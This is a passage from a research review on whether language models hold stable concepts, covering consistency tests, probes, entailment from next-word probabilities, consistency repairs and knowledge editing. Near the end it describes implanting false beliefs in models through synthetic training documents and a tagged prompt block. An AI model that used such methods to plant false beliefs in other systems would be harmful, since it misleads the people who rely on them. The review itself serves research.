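A close match would show that a model's probabilities reflect how opinion is divided in a population, but not that the model is as consistent as a person. A person who is sure the Cuba pair is a contradiction would match the population poorly but might still answer every related question consistently.

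### The structure of concepts across tasks

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether different tasks reveal the same relations among concepts. They used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, and three tasks:

- listing a concept's features and checking which features apply to which concepts
- choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third
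- rating the similarity of two things from 1 to 7

The researchers calculated the distances between the 30 concepts from each task, then measured the proportion of variation in one task's distances that another's accounted for. In humans, this proportion was 0.96 for feature lists and word choices, 0.84 for feature lists and ratings, and 0.72 for word choices and ratings. The agreement held across languages, since the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from Americans.

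For GPT-3, feature lists and word choices agreed at 0.72, but the ratings agreed with each of the other two at less than 0.5. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a common conceptual core behind all three tasks and that models may lack one. Their comparison of GPT-3 with people points to a narrower problem:

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human word choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
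| Feature lists | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Word choices | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The first two rows average 0.81, nearly as high as the 0.84 average among the human tasks. Only GPT-3's ratings stand out, so it may have had trouble using a seven-point scale. The test was also easy for people, because their answers mainly separated tools from animals. Each human structure pooled the answers of many people, which smooths out individual inconsistencies.

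Later studies have mostly measured how similar models are to people, with mixed results. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations derived from language models to predict human judgements of similarity, category membership and features such as size. The representations predicted similarity judgements better than the baselines did. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), 20 people and five models rated 766 words on ten dimensions. Larger models were closer to people, though model size explained only 16% of the variation in similarity.

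*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of properties that people and 21 models associate with abstract concepts. The best model's answers correlated with human ones at about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models resembled each other more than they resembled people, so they may share a stable structure that differs from the human one.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) gave people and eight models the same instructions for judging emotional situations, and found that the models' emotion concepts were more uniform and more sharply separated than people's. A model's judgements about "anger" and "guilt" could therefore be very consistent partly because they leave out differences that people notice.

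People may not have a single core of knowledge about a concept. According to *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026), people's associations, definitions and categories form three distinct structures. If so, some disagreement between tasks is normal, because the tasks may draw on different kinds of knowledge about the same concept.

### Whether human inconsistency settles the matter

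People have concepts even though their judgements are inconsistent, so these experiments suggest that having a concept doesn't require perfect consistency. They don't show how much inconsistency is compatible with having a concept, since the students who wavered over bookends gave consistent answers about chairs and cucumbers.

Defenders of consistency tests can reply that human lapses are patterned, confined to borderline cases, and corrected when someone points them out. There is good evidence that they are patterned, since the same objects tended to produce broken chains in different halves of Hampton's groups. Hampton also reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" follows a curve based on an item's similarity to the category, with systematic deviations. But models' errors are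 patterned too. GPT-5.4-mini's errors on Gu and Chen's questions were mostly on contrapositives and double negations.

The claim about borderline cases fits the repeated category questions well, but not belief bias, which affects arguments that are clearly valid or clearly invalid. If people do switch criteria, someone's concept of a sport may itself change from month to month, at least for borderline cases.

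There is less evidence that people correct their inconsistent judgements. The annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study withdrew some labels on review. Hampton's students kept their ratings after judging the exceptions, but nobody told them that their answers conflicted. Models can also correct themselves, and the nine models in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's study rejected faulty steps from their own proofs.

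The reply still supports a useful distinction between clear and borderline cases. A changed answer about bookends is only weak evidence that a model lacks stable concepts. A conflict over "past" and "future", like the one Wu and Last found, is stronger evidence. So are GPT-4o's conflicting judgements about game theory, which are hard to explain by vagueness because the terms have exact definitions.

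### People and models on the same questions

The studies of conceptual structure gave people and models the same items, and Madaan and colleagues used existing human labels for their items. Tests of logical consistency have much weaker human baselines. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on an assumption about how people misunderstand concepts, but neither they nor Jiang and Zhai tested people on their tasks. Blanck and colleagues checked transitivity against only a small set of their own labels.

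Pooled human answers don't show how consistent each person is. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), for instance, compares models with the majority vote of at least 17 people on which of two words is closer to a third word. The majority answer can stay the same even when each person's answer changes, and it can break a rule that every person follows. Suppose a third of people accept that P entails H, that H entails Z, and that P entails Z. Another third accept only the first step, the rest accept only the second, and both groups deny the conclusion. Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both steps and rejects the conclusion.

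To compare people and models fairly, researchers would give each person and each model whole question families, repeat the questions after a delay, and then show them any conflicts within their own answers. The questions would cover clear cases, such as whether a spaniel is a dog, and borderline ones, such as whether bookends are furniture.

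## Evidence from inside the model and from changing it

A model that answers consistently about spaniels, dogs and animals might draw on one internal representation of dogs, or it might have stored a separate sentence for each answer. The difference matters if meaning lies in how a model's internal states relate to each other, as Piantadosi and Hill hold. Asking the model more questions won't settle which is true, but researchers who have its weights can read its internal states while it processes a sentence, and can change the model and check what else changes.

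### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled sentence pairs, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them, without changing the model. If the probe does well on new pairs, the activations contain information that can be used to predict the label.

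However, a probe that takes thousands of numbers as input can learn a lot by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task for this in 2019, and *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026) applies it to NLI. Each pair gets an arbitrary label that depends only on its first noun, so all the pairs whose first noun is "woman" might be labelled contradictions. A second probe learns these labels from the same activations. Selectivity is the main probe's score minus the control probe's score.

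Ramos Fernandez probed two small models on SICK, an NLI dataset available in several languages. Olmo 3 7B learned almost entirely from English text, while Tiny Aya Global was deliberately trained to be multilingual. In Olmo's earliest layers, selectivity was about −0.2, so the probes could identify the nouns more easily than the entailments. Selectivity became positive around layers 10 to 12. The table compares the models' prompted answers with probes on the final layer, using F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

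| | English | Spanish | Dutch | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, prompted | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Olmo, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Aya, prompted | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Aya, probe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Ramos Fernandez concludes that both models encode entailment more reliably than they express it. But the comparison favours the probes, because they learned SICK's labelling conventions from 4,439 labelled pairs and the prompted models may not have had that advantage.

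The control task also doesn't rule out that the probe relies on surface cues. In the English data, word overlap between the two sentences averages 61% for entailments, 66% for contradictions and 36% for neutral pairs. A probe could therefore identify many neutral pairs from a trace of word overlap in the activations. The control task wouldn't detect this, because its labels depend on a single noun. High selectivity is good evidence that the probe isn't merely exploiting its own capacity to learn, but the probe may still be reading something simpler than entailment.

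The comparison between languages bears more directly on whether there is one shared representation. Probes trained on one language worked best on another in the middle layers, where probes trained separately on each language also had the most similar weights. English, Spanish and Dutch formed a group, with Japanese further away even in Aya. However, the four datasets are translations of the same pairs, so a cue such as word overlap could also transfer between languages.

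### Directions that track truth

Other probes read whether a model represents a single sentence as true. One method averages the activations for many true statements and for many false ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction:

θ = average for true statements − average for false statements

A new sentence with activations *x* then gets the probability σ(θ·*x*), which is high if *x* lies towards the true end of the direction θ. Researchers sometimes call this probability the model's degree of belief, but the direction might instead track something that correlates with truth, such as what most people believe.

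Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether such probes respond to context. For SNLI pairs, the model first read that a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", was correct or incorrect, and then read the hypothesis, "The children are wet". They did the same with EntailmentBank, a dataset based on school science questions. The figures below are the average probabilities that a probe of Llama 2 7B gave the hypothesis. The probe was trained by logistic regression on hypotheses without premises. With no premise, the average was 0.50.

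| Premise | EntailmentBank, entailed | EntailmentBank, contradicted | SNLI, entailed | SNLI, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Premises described as correct shifted the output the right way on both datasets, even though the probe was trained without premises. So the direction captures more than stored facts.

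The second row is less encouraging, because calling an SNLI premise incorrect had the same effect as calling it correct, and if anything a slightly larger one. If it is false that children are playing in water, that is no reason to think they are wet. The probe seems to have responded to the premise's subject matter, perhaps through an association between water and wetness, rather than to whether the premise was asserted. On EntailmentBank, calling the premise incorrect removed about two-thirds of the effect. When Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 7B on that dataset, the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions were more sensitive to whether the premise was called correct or incorrect.

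Unrelated premises, and even strings of random characters, also shifted the probes' output. In probes trained without premises, the shift was often about as large as the one a real premise caused, and in probes trained with premises it was roughly 40% to 80% as large. These measures ignore the direction of each shift, so many of the shifts may cancel out on average. Another probe classified 63% of the SNLI hypotheses correctly but barely reacted to premises, so it was effectively a hypothesis-only classifier.

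Schouten and colleagues then altered the activations in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. They moved the representation of each premise called correct towards the false end of the direction, and measured where the hypothesis ended up on the same direction. Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted hypotheses more probable. If the change had spread to everything that followed, both kinds of hypothesis would have moved towards "false". Instead, the effect depended on how the hypothesis was related to the premise, as we would expect if the model uses this direction when it draws inferences.

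The largest change was about ten percentage points, so the direction probably carries only part of the inference. Schouten and colleagues also measured the result with a probe, not with the model's answers. The direction represents truth in general, not a particular concept such as "wet" or "dog". A closer test of a concept would alter the representation of "spaniel" in "Rex is a spaniel" and check whether the model's judgements about "dog", "animal" and "cat" changed together.

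### Entailment in an ideal model's probabilities

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that a model could learn entailment just by predicting text, under strong assumptions about the people who wrote the text.

In their simplest case, speakers choose each sentence at random from those they believe. Suppose half of the speakers believe that Rex is a spaniel and half believe that he is a poodle. The first group chooses between "Rex is a spaniel" and "Rex is a dog", and the second between "Rex is a poodle" and "Rex is a dog".

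1. A speaker says "spaniel" and then "dog" with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.
2. A speaker says "spaniel" twice with the same probability, 1/8.
3. A speaker says "dog" twice with probability 1/4, because both groups can do so.
4. A speaker says "dog" and then "spaniel" with probability 1/8.

The first two numbers are equal because everyone who can say "spaniel" can also say "dog", but the last two differ because some people who say "dog" can't say "spaniel". In general, *x* entails *y* exactly when *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*), where *xy* is *x* followed directly by *y*. An ideal model has learned these probabilities exactly, so entailments can be calculated from them without asking the model whether one sentence entails another.

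People don't talk like that, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. These speakers prefer sentences that tell the listener more and cost less to say. With $ for the end of a text, the condition for *x* to entail *y* becomes

*p*(*xy*)/*p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*)/*p*(*y*$)

Each side compares how often *y* comes next with how often the text stops there. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds no information after either *x* or *y* itself. The two sides are then equal because both depend only on the effort of saying *y*.

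The proof requires speakers who believe what they say, listeners who take in everything they hear, and a model whose probabilities are exact. Word counts can replace this ideal model only for very short sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that testing ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. According to a later correction, some pairs that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

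The theorem is a good argument against the claim that a model could never learn from text alone which sentences follow from which. It does not show whether any actual model has learned this.

### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They combined the logarithms of the four probabilities into one score, which should be near zero for entailments and higher for other pairs. On four general NLI datasets, entailments had the higher scores instead. The score still separated entailments from other pairs better than chance and better than sentence length did, and models that predicted text better tended to separate them better.

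The likely fault is the assumption that speakers avoid repeating themselves. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that already followed from the five before them, and found that these made up 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source. They estimate that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. Many of the redundant sentences repeated a point for emphasis. Others summed up or drew a conclusion, as when a reviewer lists several faults in some oysters and then calls them disappointing. Merrill and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to state, which could make entailed sentences more likely. They don't yet have a full account, and the original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or".

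The reversal weakens the link between the theorem and the result. The predicted result, that entailed sentences are less likely to follow the premise, would have been hard to explain except by the model's sensitivity to redundancy. Entailed sentences are instead more likely to follow, but this may only be because they usually share a topic and many words with the premise. Comparing the score with sentence length doesn't rule this out.

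Contradiction can be measured in a similar way. A word's surprisal is −log *P*(word | preceding text), so improbable words have high surprisal. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) put each premise and hypothesis into the form "Since [premise], therefore [hypothesis]" and averaged the surprisal of the hypothesis's content words. They counted the pair as a contradiction if the average was above a threshold. With four models of three or four billion parameters, this method was right for 61.5% to 64.3% of a balanced SNLI sample, where guessing would give 50%. On simple facts from the Wikidata database, it was right 83% to 100% of the time.

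The high Wikidata scores are weak evidence of inference. Without a premise, "Valletta" had a surprisal of only 0.16 in "The capital of Malta is Valletta". Its surprisal rose to 2.5 after a false premise that gave the capital as Brasília, and to 12.8 with "since" and "therefore" added. A model that expects a sentence to repeat the one before it would show the same rise. Surprisal without any premise also separated true facts from false ones well, and accuracy fell when Shi and colleagues paired false premises with true hypotheses.

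A language model can assign low surprisal to a word that contradicts the preceding text. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", one Llama model gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal of any word. It did the same after a statement that John was not in the kitchen. When asked directly about the bedroom and the kitchen, the same model correctly reported a contradiction. Its next-word probabilities partly reflect which words tend to occur together, so a low surprisal for "kitchen" is poor evidence that the model has the wrong concept of a kitchen.

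### Repairs from outside

Some methods make a system's answers consistent without changing the model. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, ConCoRD, in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Their example concerns the question-answering model Macaw, which answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

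ConCoRD takes the model's answers with their probabilities, has a separate NLI model judge which answers support or exclude each other, and searches for the best overall combination. Accepting a statement with probability *p* multiplies the combination's score by *p*/(1 − *p*). Breaking a relation that the NLI model is confident of to degree *c* multiplies the score by 1 − *c*. Suppose the first model gives "A sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "A sparrow has feet" 0.4, and the NLI model is 80% confident that the first entails the second. If we weight the two models equally:

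| Sparrow is a bird | Sparrow has feet | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 9 × 0.67 × 1 = 6.0 |
| True | False | 9 × 1 × 0.2 = 1.8 |
| False | True | 1 × 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 |
| False | False | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.0 |

The system therefore answers that a sparrow has feet. If the NLI model had been only 20% confident, the second row would have scored 7.2 and the system would have kept the original answer. The first model's beliefs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the NLI model's confidence.

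In tests on facts about 85 animals, plants and other things, ConCoRD raised the consistency of Macaw-Large's answers from 0.835 to 0.920, and their F1 score from 0.831 to 0.914. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the NLI model's judgements with hand-collected relations, consistency was slightly higher, at 0.934, but F1 was lower, at 0.862. The NLI model may have contributed knowledge of its own as well as making the answers more consistent.

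Similar repairs work on recent models. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, which introduced ConsistencyBench, also proposes consistency-guided decoding. This method uses NLI to find and repair contradictions between answers. Across 17 models, it raised the share of consistent question sets by 6.6 points on average, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. Accuracy also rose by 2.8 points on average, which could explain much of the gain if a set counts as consistent only when every answer is correct. If errors are independent and sets have about four questions, raising accuracy from 70% to 72.8% would make about four more sets in every hundred entirely correct. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* uses a logic solver to find and repair conflicts, and reports that set consistency rose from 0.56 to 0.94 with accuracy on single questions preserved.

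Such repairs help anyone who relies on the answers, but they aren't evidence about the model's own concepts. Macaw's weights don't change, so without the checker it still gives the old answer about a sparrow's feet. Even if the combined system could be said to have the concept, that wouldn't show that Macaw has it, since a good enough checker would make an inconsistent model score well whatever its internal states. A consistency score for a commercial product is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether something corrects the answers before they appear.

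### Training on the consistency rules

A model can also learn to be consistent. Li and colleagues, whose violation rates for BERT classifiers came up earlier, turned the consistency rules into penalties during training. For symmetry of contradiction, the penalty is

|log *c*(P, H) − log *c*(H, P)|

where *c* is the probability the classifier gives to "contradiction". If it gives 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the penalty is log 3, or about 1.1, and if the two probabilities are equal it is zero. No human label is needed, so Li and colleagues could apply the penalties to 100,000 random pairs of photo captions and 100,000 random triples, alongside the usual labelled data.

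On captions that the classifier had not seen, the conditional violation rate fell from 59.7% to 25.5% for symmetry and from 15.2% to 4.2% for transitivity. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI hardly changed. However, the results for the separate transitivity rules look different. The figures come from a single training run.

| Rule | Violations when it applied: before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, then entailment, requires entailment | 16.0% | 15.1% |
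| Entailment, then contradiction, requires contradiction | 49.6% | 46.5% |
| Neutral, then entailment, excludes contradiction | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| Neutral, then contradiction, excludes entailment | 9.3% | 4.8% |

The classifier became only slightly better at following the two rules that require a definite conclusion, but the rules applied less often. It labelled 60% of the first pairs neutral before this training and 84% afterwards, and the share of triples to which the second rule applied fell from roughly 3.6% to 0.4%. Neutral is a sensible label for two random captions, so this may be an improvement. But it means the classifier mostly learned to avoid situations in which it would contradict itself. Li and colleagues add that without any labelled data, the penalties could push every answer to "neutral".

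Symmetry did improve, since reversed contradictions became more consistent even when the rule applied. This may not be evidence of stable concepts, because I would expect the same improvement from a classifier that had learned that sentence order doesn't matter for the contradiction label, whatever words the sentences contain.

 

Such a classifier could treat contradiction symmetrically and still misuse "spaniel" whichever sentence comes first. Training a model to follow a rule also makes a good score on tests of that rule weaker evidence of stable concepts. The model should do well whether or not it has them, so the likelihood ratio for passing falls towards 1.

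Rules left out of the training are more informative. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on symmetry alone, using both reversed labelled pairs and random captions, transitivity violations also fell, from 15.2% to 6.3%. The training hadn't penalised those violations, so the drop might mean that the classifier's judgements had become better connected. But violations would also fall if the classifier just predicted "neutral" more often.

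More recent methods use the same idea. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LoCo-LMs, which train a language model so that its beliefs are more likely to satisfy given logical constraints. Unlike ConCoRD's, this consistency belongs to the model itself, but it raises the same question about rules and words outside the training set.

### Learning from a dictionary

Another approach is to teach the model what words mean and test whether its judgements become more consistent. Jang (2024), in *Developing Trustworthy Language Models with Consistent Predictions*, argues that models which infer meaning only from context have trouble with negation and antonyms. Words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", often occur in similar contexts.

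Jang starts from an idea close to conceptual role semantics. An early experiment trained models to match words with their dictionary definitions, using false pairs as counterexamples. The later method trains a model to learn conceptual roles from dictionary data, then merges what it learned into an existing model's parameters, which takes far less computing power than retraining that model. This improved several types of consistency at once in *Improving Language Models Meaning Understanding and Consistency by Learning Conceptual Roles* (Jang, 2023), and the thesis also applies the method to Korean.

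Training on a dictionary gives more promising evidence than training on the rules, because a dictionary contains no instructions for labelling reversed pairs or negated sentences. If a model learns that a spaniel is a kind of dog and then answers differently worded questions about spaniels more consistently, a natural explanation is that the word's inferential role has changed.

Jang's explanation isn't the only one, since extra training and merged parameters might make a model more consistent regardless of the definitions. One could check this by giving a second model the same training with the definitions shuffled among the words, much as the control task for probes uses arbitrary labels. One could also compare words that were in the dictionary data with words that were not. If consistency improved only for the defined words, that would support Jang's explanation, while an equal improvement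 for all words would suggest a more general effect.

### Changing one belief

Editing studies change just one of a model's judgements and test whether others change with it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy and judge that a visitor from Paris would have to travel abroad to see it.

In 2023, Roi Cohen and others used a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test for "ripple effects", the changes that editing one fact should cause in the facts that depend on it. The main editing methods of the time could change the targeted fact but often failed to change the dependent ones. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The failures counted against the idea that the edited models stored each fact in one place from which all related answers followed. They could also be a fault of the methods, which might have changed only the model's response to certain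 wordings and not the underlying belief.

Newer studies often use synthetic documents to implant facts. In the version that *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false fact as true, and another model trains on them as ordinary text. The paper reports training 25 models this way, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that facts implanted through synthetic documents often carried over to related questions, including rough numerical estimates several steps removed from the fact. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were much more brittle.

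*Believe It or Not* reports that a Llama model rated documents on many of the subjects as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Afterwards, it rated documents on the same subject as more realistic. The new belief might explain this, since a text seems more realistic to a reader who accepts its assumptions. But the model had also just seen thousands of similar documents, so familiarity could explain it equally well.

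*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tries to get the same effect without a separate training run for every fact. It trains one model on documents about many facts, always placing the relevant fact in a tagged block at the start, so that the model learns to treat whatever appears there as true. This worked better than putting the fact in an ordinary prompt, but the model gave up the resulting beliefs more easily under repeated challenge than the 25 separately trained models did. Resistance to challenge is a kind of stability, but a model could keep asserting a sentence when challenged without drawing any conclusions from it.

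### Consequences that nobody trained

If a model is edited to change one fact and its answers then reflect a consequence it was not trained on, that is stronger evidence than agreement among its existing answers, which it could have memorised. A model that had memorised "spaniels are dogs", "dogs are animals" and "spaniels are animals" separately would pass a transitivity test without connecting them. After an edit, the original training text no longer supplies the right answers. If the model is taught only that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then places it in Italy, it must have combined the new fact with information it already had about Rome.

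A model with connected beliefs and one that stores separate facts may answer ordinary questions equally well, in which case a correct answer doesn't help distinguish them. Suppose that after one fact is edited, the connected model draws the correct new conclusion 80% of the time, while the other does so 10% of the time by luck. Each correct conclusion is then 8 times as likely if the model's beliefs are connected, and three independent ones are 512 times as likely.

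This holds only if the training documents left the consequence out. Ten thousand documents that assume the tower is in Rome will probably mention Italy, so the model may have memorised the correct answer about Italy rather than inferred it. Researchers would have to find and remove each consequence from the documents, or test conclusions that depend on two edits made separately. They would also have to check that unrelated beliefs stayed the same, because a model that now placed every landmark in Italy would also pass.

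Most edits change a model's beliefs about particular people and places, not its concepts. They can still provide evidence about concepts. If a model is edited to believe that a tower is in Rome and then infers that the tower is in Italy, it is using the inferential role of "in" on a case it can't have memorised. To test the concept of a dog, a researcher could invent a breed, train a model on documents that call it a breed of dog but describe only its colour and where it comes from, and then ask the model whether a member of this breed is an animal, whether it could be a cat, and whether a vet might treat it. A model with a stable concept of a dog should draw the same conclusions about the new breed as about other dogs, both in a quiz and in a letter to a vet.
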